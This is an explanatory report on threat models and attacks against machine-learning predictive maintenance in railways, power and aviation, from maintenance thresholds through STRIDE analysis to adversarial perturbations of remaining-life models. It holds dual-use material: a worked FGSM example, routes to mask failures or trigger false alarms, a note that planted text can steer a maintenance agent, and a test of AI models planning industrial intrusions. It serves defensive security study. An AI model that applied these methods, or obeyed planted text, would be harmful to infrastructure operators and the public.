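# Attacks on machine-learning predictive maintenance in critical infrastructure: threat models and costs

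## How machine learning predicts failures and schedules maintenance

Predictive maintenance means servicing a component when data about its condition indicate that it will soon fail, instead of on a fixed schedule or after a breakdown. Operators of railways, power plants, wind farms, water systems and aircraft make these predictions with machine-learning software that has learned from past sensor readings how a part behaves as it wears out. An attacker who corrupts the predictions can cause an operator to scrap good parts or keep failing parts in service, and an attacker who blocks them leaves the operator without a forecast. The harm from either attack depends on how the operator turns sensor readings into maintenance jobs.

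### Three ways to decide when to repair

The simplest policy is corrective maintenance, or run-to-failure, in which operators repair a machine only after it breaks. This needs little planning and almost no money up front. *A Survey of Predictive Maintenance Methods* (Jamshidi, Kim and Arif, 2025) describes it as suitable mainly for equipment whose failure does little damage. For other equipment, it leads to unplanned stops, emergency repairs and sometimes danger.

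Under scheduled maintenance, mechanics service machines after a fixed period of calendar time or a set number of running hours. This makes breakdowns rarer and budgets steadier, but mechanics also replace parts with plenty of life left. Fallahi, Yildirim and colleagues (2025), in *A Sensor-Driven Optimization Framework for Asset Management in Energy Systems*, attribute the problem in hydropower to the assumption that all machines of one type wear in the same way. Because they wear differently, a single interval is too early for some generators and too late for others, so the operator pays for unnecessary work and can still have a catastrophic failure.

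Predictive maintenance schedules work using evidence about each machine instead of a fixed interval common to all of them. That evidence can support a diagnosis, which estimates the machine's present state, or a prognosis, which also estimates how the damage will progress. A diagnostic alert often means stopping the machine now, while a prognosis leaves time to order a part and choose a convenient day. Fallahi and colleagues, who use the near-synonym condition-based maintenance, cite surveys from several industries in which it cut maintenance costs by up to 30% and downtime by up to 45%. Those figures are the upper ends of a range and come from a 2010 source. Many operators hesitate to adopt the approach because the sensors and software are expensive.

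Predicting failures is particularly important in critical infrastructure because one failed component can stop a whole service. Metro trains in Porto, Portugal, have an air production unit, a compressor system that supplies the suspension, among other things. The trains have no backup unit, so a train must leave service for repair when its unit fails. Veloso, Gama and colleagues (2022), in *A Benchmark dataset for predictive maintenance*, report that the fixed limits used in traditional maintenance typically do not detect these failures in advance, and that faults during operation led to more than 170 cancelled trips in 2017.

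Some of these systems are already in daily use. On Britain's East Coast Main Line, the train operator LNER and the infrastructure owner Network Rail have equipped nine trains and locomotives with PANDAS, which uses machine learning to monitor the contact between the overhead wire and the pantograph, the arm that draws current from it. PANDAS detects existing damage, so it is closer to diagnosis than to prognosis. According to LNER's *Keeping customers moving* (2026), the system led to the removal of 19 overhead line defects in 12 months. Network Rail's engineers believe these could have caused at least four major incidents, each typically causing over 4,000 minutes of delay and around 50 full or partial cancellations. For the Greater Anglia routes, Network Rail's *GBR Anglia in action* (2026) reports that on-board monitoring has helped prevent 15 overhead line incidents since November 2025,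 saving an estimated 22,000 delay minutes. This is about 1,500 minutes per incident, well under half of LNER's figure. Both figures are operators' estimates of delays that did not happen, so they are better evidence that the technology is in use than of how much it saves.

The New York Power Authority uses predictive software to forecast equipment failures at 16 power plants and on more than 1,400 circuit miles of transmission line. Its chief executive, Justin Driscoll, said that more than 150,000 sensors send readings to one office, where staff compare them with a "digital twin", a computer model of how the equipment behaves when it runs properly (American Public Power Association, 2025).

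### From a sensor reading to a work order

On a Porto train, a sensor reads the compressor's pressure once per second. An on-board device, the gateway, collects the readings and sends them every five minutes over the mobile phone network to a remote server, which stores them. Preprocessing software then puts the pressure readings and other signals on a common scale and cuts them into overlapping stretches called sliding windows, because the course of the pressure over time reveals much more than a single value. The model takes a window as input and returns a prediction.

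If the prediction crosses a limit the operator has set, the system raises an alert. A planner weighs the alert against the timetable, the stock of spare parts and the free places in the workshop, then issues a work order. In some newer designs, a language-model agent does part of this job. A mechanic opens the unit, repairs or replaces parts as needed, and records what was wrong. Models learn from such records. Veloso and colleagues, for example, took the true failure dates in their data from the company's maintenance reports. An error in a record can therefore end up in the next model's training data.

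Some systems process sensor data before transmitting it. *Optimizing Predictive Maintenance* (Stern, Hallmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a project on a rural German railway that records the sound travelling through axles and rails. The raw recordings are too large to send over the 4G link, so a processor inside the sensor unit converts them into a list of frequencies and their strengths and sends only this list. Staff collect the raw recordings on a hard drive once a week. For labels, drivers leave voice notes about unusual events and fill in a form after their shift, and the head mechanic records each vehicle's defects on arrival and its condition on departure. A sensor in the track outside the workshop records every vehicle before and after repair. The system is intended to give the workshop foreman a list of recommended measures.

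Stern and colleagues store all of this in a distributed ledger, a shared database that keeps every earlier version of an entry. This makes later tampering visible, but it cannot correct a reading that was false when it arrived. When the paper was written, the project was still installing its sensors and had not trained its models, so the paper describes a design without evidence of how well it predicts.

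### What the model predicts, and how a threshold turns it into action

Most predictive maintenance models produce one of two outputs. The first is a failure class, which labels each window of data "about to fail" or "healthy", usually based on the probability that the component will fail within a set period. Someone has to choose that period. *MetroPT*, the 2022 Porto dataset, records when each failure began. Using those records, *An Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Railway Predictive Maintenance using Data Streams* (2025) labelled every reading from the two hours before a failure as a failure. Two hours is the minimum notice the metro company needs to take a train off the tracks safely.

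The other output, and the more common one in research, is the remaining useful life (RUL), the predicted time or number of operating cycles before the component fails. For a machine that fails at cycle $T$, the true value at cycle $t$ is

$$RUL_t = T - t.$$

A model can estimate this number directly. It can also forecast the sensor readings, or a single health index built from them, and find when the forecast passes a failure limit.

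Either output leads to a maintenance decision only when it crosses a threshold. Suppose an airline needs 20 flights' notice to get an engine part and a workshop slot, and adds a margin of 10 flights for error. Counting each flight as one cycle, it orders a replacement when the predicted RUL falls to 30 cycles or fewer. At cycle 160 the model predicts 34, so the airline takes no action. At cycle 165 it predicts 28, and the airline books the replacement for cycle 185. If the prediction is right, the part would have failed at cycle 193, so the airline gives up eight cycles of use. If the prediction is 15 cycles too high, the part fails at cycle 178, seven flights before the scheduled replacement. If it is 15 cycles too low, the part would have lasted until cycle 208, and the airline gives up 23 cycles of use.

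When a model predicts a failure class, the operator applies the threshold to a probability instead of a cycle count. An operator might act at 50%, or at 30% if a breakdown would be very costly. With either type of prediction, a change matters most near the threshold. The airline's plans stay the same if predicted remaining life falls from 110 cycles to 90, but the airline postpones the order if it rises from 28 to 34, because that crosses the threshold.

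### False alarms and missed failures

A false alarm is a prediction that a healthy component is about to fail. A missed failure is a failure in service that comes without enough warning to act, so an alert that reaches the Porto control room ten minutes before the compressor stops still counts as a miss. The table gives invented results for 1,000 components, ten of which are about to fail.

| | Component is about to fail | Component is healthy |
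|---|---|---|
| Model raises an alert in time | 8 correct warnings | 12 false alarms |
| Model raises no alert in time | 2 missed failures | 978 correctly left alone |

Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here 8 of 20, or 40%. Recall is the share of failures that the model caught in time, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Lowering the probability threshold for an alert usually raises recall and lowers precision, since the model then flags more doubtful cases. The best threshold depends on the cost of each kind of error, and a missed failure often costs far more than an unneeded inspection. The evaluation that Veloso and colleagues propose for the Porto data adds up the two kinds of error, which treats them as equally bad. Jamshidi and colleagues describe work on truck compressors that instead scored models by the money they would save, given the relative cost of planned and unplanned repairs.

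Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right, is a poor guide because failures are rare. The model in the table is right in 98.6% of cases, but a model that never raised an alert would be right in 99% and would miss every failure. Researchers therefore report precision and recall, or give the few failures extra weight in training. One model in the survey by Jamshidi and colleagues weighted failures 100 to 1 and caught all of them.

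The data contain few failures partly because safety-critical machines seldom fail, and partly because operators replace parts early, which prevents the failures a model needs to learn from. In *Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Dataset under Real Flight Conditions for Prognostics and Diagnostics*, Arias Chao, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021) add that manufacturers and operators are reluctant to publish the failure data they have, because failures are sensitive and may have legal consequences.

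### The benchmarks: C-MAPSS and MetroPT-3

Because of this shortage, much research, including most studies of attacks, relies on simulated engines. C-MAPSS is NASA's collection of simulated data on turbofan engines run to failure. Saxena, Goebel and colleagues produced it by starting each engine at a random level of wear and imposing an exponential loss of air flow and efficiency (*Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation*, 2008). According to NASA's *CMAPSS Jet Engine Simulated Data* (2025), every engine runs normally at first and later develops a fault. The training records continue until failure, but the test records end earlier, and the task is to predict how many cycles each engine has left.

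Each cycle yields one row of data, with three operating settings and 21 sensor channels. *A comprehensive study on causal discovery between degradation paths* (2026) uses the subset FD003 and keeps only 14 of the channels because the other seven are constant. The four subsets differ in difficulty, as the counts in *A Deep Learning-Based Stacking Ensemble Framework for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life* (2026) show.

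| Subset | Training engines | Test engines | Operating conditions | Fault modes | Life of training engines (cycles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 128–362 |
| FD002 | 260 | 259 | 6 | 1 | 128–378 |
| FD003 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 2 | 145–525 |
| FD004 | 249 | 248 | 6 | 2 | 128–543 |

NASA's page gives the two engine counts for FD004 the other way round. In the datasets with a single fault mode, the fault is wear in the high-pressure compressor. FD003 and FD004 also include wear in the fan.

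Most studies do not ask a model for the full remaining life. They cap it at 125 cycles, and *Liquid Latent State Dynamics for Interpretable Turbofan Degradation Modeling* (2026) gives the usual target, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$RUL_t^{cap} = \frac{\min(RUL_t,\,125)}{125}.$$

An engine that will last 200 cycles thus carries the label 125 until cycle 75, after which the label falls by one per cycle. The cap makes sense because an engine with no fault yet shows little sign of when it will fail. It is just below the shortest life in the training data, 128 cycles, so every training engine starts with the label 125. Because of the cap, a prediction near 125 means "125 or more", and these studies provide little information about errors among healthy engines.

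The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *MetroPT-3 Dataset* (2023) contains 1,516,948 real readings of 15 signals, such as pressures, oil temperature and motor current, from the air production unit of a Porto metro train between February and August 2020. The individual readings are unlabelled, but company reports list four failures, all air leaks, which together last about 88 hours, or roughly 2% of the recorded time. The repository suggests training on the first month, but the first failure falls on 18 April. A model trained on that month has no failure examples, so it can only learn normal operation and flag departures from it. With four failures to test on, detecting one more or one fewer changes recall by 25 percentage points.

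C-MAPSS contains hundreds of failures, but Arias Chao and colleagues find its realism limited in two ways. It represents flight by only six snapshots of cruising, and the start of a fault does not depend on how hard the engine has worked. A model can therefore learn how a fault grows but not when one will begin. They warn that algorithms developed on such data often fail to transfer to real applications. Their successor dataset, N-CMAPSS, simulates climb, cruise and descent from recorded flights of a commercial jet and ties the start of a fault to the engine's past load, though the engines and their failures are still simulated.

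C-MAPSS also leaves out much of the pipeline, such as mobile links that drop out, planners who doubt alerts and mechanics who find that a part is healthy. A study that attacks a model on C-MAPSS can measure how many cycles the prediction moved, but not whether anyone would have replaced the engine or at what cost. Those outcomes depend on the operator's thresholds, spare parts and inspections, which are not in the data.

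## Building the threat model: what to protect, who might attack and what they can reach

A threat model is a written account of what in a system is worth protecting, who might want to harm it, where they could get in and what they could do from there. Mauri and Damiani, in *STRIDE-AI*, divide the work into five steps. The analyst states the security properties the system should have, surveys its parts and their outside connections, selects the parts that matter for security, lists the threats to each, and checks whether known attacks show the system to be vulnerable. In predictive maintenance, the system extends from the sensor to the work order and includes the repair records used to train the next model.

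### Assets, trust boundaries and entry points

CYSIS, a German working group on the security of safety-critical infrastructure, applies this kind of analysis to railway signalling and track equipment in *IT/OT-Security for Internet of Railway Things (IoRT)* (2021). The main assets it identifies are the sensor readings, the datasets that a trackside gateway builds from them, and the predictions. It also lists the models, filter rules and access permissions, along with the hardware and software that run everything.

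CYSIS ranks authenticity and integrity highest because the operator must know that a reading came from its own sensor and that nobody changed it in transit. It ranks confidentiality lower because the readings hold no personal data or trade secrets, although someone who also had the track plans could work out which equipment is in poor condition.

Repair records and the alert threshold also need protection, the records because later models learn from them. In the airline example, the airline needs 20 flights' notice, so an attacker who cut the ordering threshold from 30 cycles to 10 would make every order late without changing the readings or the model.

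A trust boundary is a line in the system where one side should check what it receives from the other, usually because different people control the two sides or because an attacker can reach one of them more easily. On the Porto metro, one boundary lies between the train's gateway and the mobile phone network, another between that network and the company's server, and a third where workshop records enter the training data. If a vendor hosts the model, a fourth surrounds the vendor's cloud.

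The entry points are the places where an attacker could cross such a line. CYSIS lists the sensors, the gateway beside the track, the maintenance service in the control centre and the links between them. Many of the devices stand in the open across Germany without physical protection, so someone on site could replace a sensor or a whole gateway with a compromised one. The maintenance service also has an internet interface through which manufacturers can request readings or reports. CYSIS assumes that the link from the track to the control centre is secure because it runs over a network cleared for safety-critical data, but this assumption does not apply to Porto's system, which uses a mobile phone link.

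### Three goals and seven points of access

An attacker can aim for three results. A false-alarm attack makes healthy components look close to failure, and a failure-masking attack makes failing components look healthy. Both are performance degradation attacks, which make the predictions worse while the service keeps running. An availability attack stops the operator from getting usable predictions in time.

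| Point of access | False alarms | Masked failures | Loss of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Disturbed or substitute sensor gives readings typical of wear | Substitute sensor gives normal readings from a worn part | Sensor is dead or disconnected |
| Network link | Altered readings resemble a fault | Old, healthy readings replace current ones | Jamming or flooding blocks the data |
| Data store | False entries resemble a fault | Wrong timestamps make real warning signs look irrelevant | Readings are missing or unreadable |
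| Labels and maintenance records | Healthy periods carry the label "failure" | Real failures carry the label "healthy" | Records are too unreliable for retraining |
| Training pipeline | Corrupted model underestimates remaining life | Model ignores faults when a chosen pattern appears | No working model comes out of training |
| Vendor's cloud | Altered model or threshold raises needless alerts for many customers | Altered model or threshold suppresses alerts for many customers | Outage cuts off every customer |
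| Documents read by an agent | Planted text leads the agent to order needless work | Planted text leads the agent to dismiss a real alert | Planted text leads the agent to stall |

The columns overlap. CYSIS points out that an operator may interpret missing data as an equipment failure, so an attacker who can only block readings may still trigger an expensive response.

The rows differ in how soon an attack takes effect and how many machines it can affect. A false reading from one sensor immediately affects one machine. A false label has no effect until someone trains the next model, but it can then affect every machine that model monitors. Corrupting the training data or training process is called poisoning. The hidden rule in the training-pipeline row is called a backdoor.

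Failure-masking attacks also cannot create a fault, a limitation that the table does not show. Few components are close to failure at any one time, so hiding the warnings about a randomly chosen component would usually achieve nothing for a long time. By contrast, an attacker with access can cause false alarms and outages at any time.

CYSIS rates needless work caused by wrong predictions as "very likely" in an unprotected system, with a high financial impact. It says the damage from masked failures depends on whether the railway still carries out its periodic manual inspections. These ratings are specialists' judgements, and CYSIS gives no measurements to support them.

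### What the attacker knows

The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning partly by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model itself, including its internal parameters, and can calculate the small change to the input, called an adversarial perturbation, that will move the prediction furthest. A black-box attacker knows nothing about the model's internals and can at most observe its inputs and outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge and might know the type of model and the list of sensors but not the parameters. Sánchez Collado (2026), in *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids*, associates white-box attacks with insiders and considers grey-box knowledge more common in practice.

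Attackers can learn more about a model over time. Jaal and Bahsi, in *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems*, describe an eavesdropper who records queries and predictions, trains a "shadow" copy of the model on them, and develops the attack on the copy. Attackers can also learn from tools that show which inputs drove a prediction. Operators are adding these tools partly because European Union law requires transparency for high-risk AI, including in critical infrastructure. Sánchez Collado found that such explanations helped attackers choose what to change across several smart-grid systems. If a maintenance dashboard lists oil temperature as the main reason for an alert, anyone who can read the dashboard learns which reading matters most.

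An attacker at the sensor may fail even with full knowledge of the model. On the rural German railway, the sensor unit sends a list of frequencies instead of raw sound. An attacker might calculate a list that fools the model, but would still have to produce a physical sound that converts to that list. Sánchez Collado discusses this as the inverse feature-mapping problem and adds that changes in energy systems must also remain physically plausible. An attacker who can alter the data after the conversion does not need to make the sound. Experiments that edit the numbers in a benchmark such as C-MAPSS therefore represent an attacker with access to the data after the sensor, who is stronger than a trespasser beside the track.

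### STRIDE, category by category

STRIDE is a checklist from Microsoft for ordinary software. Its letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

Spoofing is posing as someone or something else. An unauthorized device could pose as a Porto train's gateway and send the server fake pressure readings, or a fake server could send the planner fake predictions. Tampering is changing data or software without permission. It includes false data injection, which is replacing or altering sensor readings before the model receives them, and edits to a stored model or a repair record.

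Repudiation means that someone can deny an action because no reliable trace of it exists. If several mechanics share a login and one of them enters "no fault found" for a damaged compressor, nobody can later establish who wrote it. The distributed ledger in the German project addresses this threat, at least for changes to existing entries.

Information disclosure would occur if someone removed the filters on the manufacturers' interface and complete condition records leaked. An outsider can build a shadow model from these records, although the leak alone does not change any maintenance job. Denial of service includes flooding the network or crashing the gateway. CYSIS adds that storage in the field can fill up during a long interruption, so some readings may still be missing after the link returns.

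Elevation of privilege means gaining more rights than an account should have. A technician's remote login might be meant only for checking whether a sensor is working, but a flaw could let its user replace the model.

Some attacks on predictions are easy to miss when using this list. A mechanic authorised to fill in repair forms can enter false information, and someone can place a heat source next to a temperature sensor without violating any software rule. An analyst could classify both as tampering, but only after recognising that the model depends on labels and physical surroundings.

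### What STRIDE-AI adds

Mauri and Damiani keep the six threats but redefine the security property that each one violates so that it applies to models and their data.

| Property | Threat to it | Meaning for a machine-learning system |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Spoofing | It is possible to verify that an output came from the model |
| Integrity | Tampering | Unauthorised parties cannot change or add to information used or produced during the model's life |
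| Non-repudiation | Repudiation | Nobody can deny that the model produced an output |
| Confidentiality | Information disclosure | Using the model reveals only its input and output |
| Availability | Denial of service | The model's outputs are useful and clearly differ from random noise |
| Authorisation | Elevation of privilege | Only authorised parties can submit inputs and receive outputs |

The analyst then lists the machine-learning assets, considers how each can fail, and assigns each the properties that would prevent that failure. The list includes assets that a conventional review could easily miss. One is the validation data, the examples developers use during training to judge when to stop. Mauri and Damiani warn that changing even a single validation example may falsely raise the measured error and end training too early. Another is the set of test cases kept back for checking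 a model in service. If an attacker corrupts these cases, a bad model can pass.

The case study is a failure-prediction pipeline at Light-source, a European renewable energy company. Sensors at power station sites send data to a data logger, a card that adds a cryptographic signature. The data then go to the company's servers, which remove metadata, and on to a separate platform that trains and runs the model. The platform sends its predictions back to a dashboard that employees use to plan maintenance.

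The method requires integrity and authenticity for the stream of training data, so the threats to examine are tampering and spoofing. An attacker can tamper by injecting data that never came from the company, or by flipping the labels on genuine data so that "failure" becomes "healthy". Mauri and Damiani rule out injection because the loggers sign what they send. Flipping remains possible because the company adds the labels on its own servers, after the loggers have signed the data. Like the German project's ledger, a signature also doesn't protect against a reading that was false from the start.

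They then score the two threats from 1 to 10 on five scales, including potential damage and ease of exploitation. Tampering averages 4.4 and spoofing 4.0, both "medium risk". The difference means little, since Mauri and Damiani note that this scoring method is subjective and can give inconsistent results. The finding about labels is more useful because it identifies a specific place where the existing protection stops.

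Jaal and Bahsi (2025) wanted to cover conventional and machine-learning attacks in a single threat model. They chose a healthcare system whose layout is close to that of a monitored train. Sensors on a patient send readings through a phone to a central server, which queries a prediction model. They drew the system as a data-flow diagram with 10 processes, two data stores, 25 data flows and two groups of outside users, and divided it with six security boundaries. STRIDE specifies which threats to consider for each kind of element. A data flow, for instance, is open to tampering, disclosure and denial of service.

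For the machine-learning parts they found 18 threats, 10 conventional and eight specific to machine learning. Both kinds often apply to the same data flow in the diagram. On the flow that carries a patient's readings to the model, eavesdropping is a conventional threat and an adversarial perturbation is a machine-learning one, and an attacker may have to eavesdrop first. The same holds for compressor readings sent to a maintenance model. An operator who encrypts and authenticates that link makes both attacks harder.

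How the analyst draws the machine-learning model in the diagram also affects which threats the analysis covers. Some earlier studies drew it as an external entity, for which STRIDE considers few threats. Jaal and Bahsi drew the model registry, where models are kept, as a data store, so their analysis included theft and replacement of the model. They criticise a 2022 follow-up to STRIDE-AI for using non-standard diagrams whose connection to the listed threats is unclear.

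Their study assumes that one organisation does everything in-house, so it leaves out the vendor's cloud, which many maintenance operators would need to include. Its validation was also limited. Four experts from the researchers' professional networks agreed that the threats were relevant, and some asked for more on insiders and physical attacks. For a maintenance system, it is probably most practical to draw Jaal and Bahsi's single diagram and check it against Mauri and Damiani's asset list, including the labels.

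### Two meanings of "availability"

The word "availability" causes confusion between security staff and machine-learning researchers. In ordinary security, a service is available if authorised people can reach it when they need it. Vassilev, of NIST, defines the term similarly for AI, describing an "availability breakdown" as a disruption of timely and reliable access to the model.

In much of the machine-learning literature, a model can count as unavailable if its answers are worthless, even when it responds promptly. Mauri and Damiani define availability as requiring useful outputs, so they say that an attacker who fills the training data with random samples "targets availability". Sánchez Collado likewise classes indiscriminate poisoning, which ruins a model's overall accuracy, as an attack on availability, along with "sponge" attacks, which exhaust the resources of the computer running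 the model.

Here, "availability attack" means only an attack that stops the operator from getting usable predictions in time. Poisoning that ruins overall accuracy while the service keeps running is a performance degradation attack. The distinction matters because staff who see a blank dashboard know they have no forecast and can turn to a fallback schedule, the inspections or replacements an operator uses when predictions are missing or distrusted, whereas they may act on plausible but wrong numbers for months. An attack can also change from one type to the other, for example when staff notice the bad predictions and switch the system off.

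### Who has a motive

States may want to disrupt a rival's infrastructure or prepare to do so later. They have the resources to study a target for a long time, and some states already reach industrial equipment, as they did in the intrusions that US agencies described in 2026.

Extortionists need the victim to notice the harm and believe that payment will end it, so loss of service suits them best. They could also claim to have altered an unknown number of maintenance records, and the operator would then have to check them all.

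Insiders have the easiest access. Mechanics write the labels, data engineers run the training pipeline, and planners can change thresholds. They may act on a grievance or for a more ordinary reason. For example, a mechanic might record a part as healthy to hide a skipped inspection.

A supplier that both hosts the model and sells the spare parts would earn money from false alarms. Small errors would be enough, and a model that made them would look cautious to the customer. In the airline example, a prediction 15 cycles too low nearly tripled the engine life that the airline gave up.

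Competitors usually have the weakest access, but they may be able to influence data that others use. Mauri and Damiani cite reports of companies publishing biased data in the hope that rivals would train models on it.

The case for including extortionists, insiders and suppliers rests on their incentives and opportunities rather than on documented attacks on maintenance models. The evidence for state-linked intruders is much stronger, but it concerns other targets.

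### Intrusions into industrial systems in 2026

Those targets are mostly operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory from the FBI and six other US agencies, describes attacks since at least March on programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run equipment such as pumps and valves. The victims included water, energy and government organisations.

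The intruders changed the controllers' programs and falsified the displays that staff watch. They also disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without any warning. At one site they left the program's normal functions in place and added instructions that overrode the safe operating limits. Some victims suffered disruption and financial loss.

Drives & Controls (2026) reports cyberattacks on water utilities in at least seven US states. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reports that hackers affected water pressure in some towns, and that officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. Sabin also cites a report in The Telegraph that Iran-backed hackers caused a four-day shutdown at a British power plant without affecting the wider electricity supply.

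AI has "dramatically" cut the expertise and time such intrusions require, according to the NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (August 2026). It warns that attackers are using AI to write scripts against this widely used family of controllers. The agencies that issued the warning judge that the attackers are probably exploring targets and preparing for later disruption. The scripts pose as legitimate monitoring tools, so they may be harder to spot in a plant with many maintenance tools that also collect readings from equipment.

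*AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes a test in which the security company Frenos gave 10 AI models information about industrial targets and had them plan the steps to a set objective. In 2,520 attempts to construct complete plans, three models succeeded about 90% of the time. Three others that Frenos counted as frontier models succeeded between 17.9% and 31.9% of the time, and the best US model with freely downloadable weights only 5.2%. Frenos did not name the models. These were plans on paper, so the success rates do not measure how often a real intrusion would work, but at least some models can do work that used to require a specialist.

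The most recent warning is broader. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, reports that on 5 December the FBI said AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. The warning concerns breaches of computer systems and data theft, and Skinner does not report that the attackers reached industrial controls.

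None of these accounts describes an attack on a predictive-maintenance model. They show that capable intruders are inside some industrial networks and that more people can now try to break in. Any argument that someone would target the predictions must therefore rely on experiments and on reasoning about motive and access.

### Why not attack the controls directly?

One objection to that reasoning is that someone who can already reprogram a pump controller has no need to falsify a vibration reading and wait for a bearing to fail. Changing the controls works immediately, requires no knowledge of the prediction model, and does not depend on a planner believing a false number or on a part already being worn. The intruders in the FBI's advisory targeted the controllers, displays and alarms, which is consistent with this objection.

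But the objection applies only to attackers with access to the controls, and many people who can reach maintenance data do not have that access. Plants send readings to remote servers, manufacturers and cloud services, while a well-designed system keeps its controllers off the internet. In the railway architecture that CYSIS analysed, the maintenance service has an internet interface, but the control components have no direct internet connection. CYSIS also requires strict separation between systems with low and high safety ratings. An intruder in the maintenance service would therefore still not have direct access to the signals.

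Not every design has this gap. CYSIS recommends running maintenance and control software in isolated compartments on the same trackside computer, and using the railway's protected network for both. Maintenance data are then no longer much easier to reach remotely, although someone beside the track can still reach the sensors.

Delay can also help the attacker. A sudden change to a controller starts an investigation, whereas a bearing that fails three months after a missed warning looks like wear. That suits an insider who fears discovery, or a state that wants to weaken a rival's equipment without admitting it. However, the attacker cannot choose the day of the failure, and a routine inspection may find the damage first. The controls are therefore still the better target for a state that wants to stop power or water during a particular crisis.

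An attacker might also combine the two. Damage done through the controls can show up in vibration or temperature readings before a machine breaks, and a maintenance model might detect it. The attacker could mask those readings to keep staff from noticing in time, which was also the purpose of the falsified displays in the 2026 intrusions.

The objection is weakest against attackers who gain from the maintenance work itself. A supplier paid for each replacement gains nothing from wrecking a pump controller, and a mechanic covering up a skipped inspection only needs a record that the part was sound.

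## Altered sensor readings that shift the prediction

A remaining-life model calculates its prediction from sensor readings, so anyone who can change the readings can change the prediction without altering the model. Some changes are simple, such as lowering one temperature by a fixed amount, while others require the attacker to do calculations on the model. Researchers have tested both kinds since 2019, mostly on simulated engines, and both have produced errors of tens of cycles. Underestimating remaining life can waste a good part, while overestimating it can leave a failing one in service. The experiments disagree on which direction the errors take.

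### From false data to computed perturbations

In the simplest false data injection, the attacker adds an amount $a$ to the true reading $x$, so the model receives $x + a$. This takes little knowledge. An attacker who knows only that worn engines run hot can lower the reported temperature and expect the predicted life to rise. But they don't know how heavily the model relies on that temperature, so they may change it too little to matter or so much that staff notice.

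An attacker who has the model can calculate which small changes will have the most effect. The best-known way to do this is the fast gradient sign method, which researchers first used to fool image classifiers. For a model that predicts remaining life, the formula is

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x J\right), \qquad J = \left(f(x) - y\right)^2.$$

Here $x$ is the set of sensor readings in the window and $x'$ is the altered set. The model's prediction is $f(x)$, the true remaining life is $y$, and the loss $J$ is the squared error between them. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ contains one number per reading, the rate at which the loss grows as that reading rises. The sign function keeps only whether that number is positive or negative, and $\varepsilon$ sets the size of the change, which is the same for every reading.

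Suppose a model uses a temperature $x_1$ and a pressure $x_2$, both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$f(x) = 100 - 100x_1 + 40x_2.$$

With $x_1 = 0.80$ and $x_2 = 0.20$, the model predicts 28 cycles, so the airline in the earlier example, which orders at 30 or fewer, orders a part. Suppose the engine has 25 cycles left, which makes the prediction 3 too high. The gradient of the loss is $2 \times 3 \times (-100, 40) = (-600, 240)$, and its signs are $-1$ and $+1$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the attack lowers the temperature reading to 0.75 and raises the pressure reading to 0.25. The model now predicts 35 cycles, so the airline doesn't order the part yet.

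If the engine had 31 cycles left instead, the prediction of 28 would be 3 too low, both signs would flip, and the altered readings would lower the prediction to 21. The method enlarges whatever error the model already makes, so an attacker who wants false alarms or masked failures has to target the prediction instead of the error.

Changing two readings shifts the prediction by only 7 cycles, but real models have many more inputs. A model that reads 14 sensors over 80 cycles has 1,120. If a full-scale change in any one input moved the prediction by 10 cycles, a change of 0.01 would move it by only 0.1 cycles. Calculated changes all push the prediction in the same direction, so changing every input by 0.01 would move it by 112 cycles. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the prediction by about 3 cycles.

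That arithmetic assumes a linear model. In a neural network, the gradient changes as the readings change, so a single large step may overshoot. Iterated methods take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each, without letting any reading move further than $\varepsilon$ in total. Some start from several random points, which makes the search less likely to stop at a mediocre perturbation. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern of changes that works on most windows of data. The attacker can compute it in advance, so the attack itself requires neither the current readings nor much computing power.

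### What the early experiments found

The first experiment used crude false data. In *False Data Injection Attacks in Internet of Things and Deep Learning*, Mode, Calyam and Hoque (2019) trained three neural networks on the C-MAPSS subset FD001: a convolutional network (CNN), which detects short patterns in the readings, and an LSTM and a GRU, which both carry information forward from earlier readings. The researchers altered three of the 21 sensor channels from cycle 130, roughly where these engines begin to deteriorate, by adding either random noise of 0.01% to 0.05% or a constant 0.02%. The false readings lasted until the end of the engine's life in the continuous attack and for 20 cycles in the interim attack.

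The table gives the root-mean-square error (RMSE), in cycles, for the least and most affected models. RMSE is a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses.

| Model | No attack | Interim, constant | Interim, random | Continuous, constant | Continuous, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 5.36 | 17.64 | 19.30 | 35.38 | 43.80 |
| CNN | 7.50 | 31.46 | 46.91 | 85.07 | 139.15 |

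For one engine that the researchers examined in detail, the predicted life rose to about 200 cycles with the GRU and the LSTM while the real engine kept wearing out. After the interim attack, the prediction took more than 45 cycles to recover, although the false data had lasted only 20. The GRU reads 80 cycles at a time, so false readings stay in its window long after they stop arriving. The CNN's prediction jumped above its starting value. Mode and colleagues expect that staff would probably treat such a jump as a fault in the engine or the prediction system, so the largest error in the table may be less useful to an attacker than a smaller one.

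A year later, Mode and Hoque (2020), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)*, computed perturbations for the same three types of network, using the one-step method and an iterated version with 100 steps. They tested 37 engines with at least 150 cycles of data. The one-step attack roughly doubled the RMSE, and the iterated attack roughly quadrupled it. Both methods enlarge existing errors, so the direction of the shift varied by engine. With the CNN, the iterated attack raised the prediction for one engine from 125 to 250 and lowered the prediction for another from 132 to 78.

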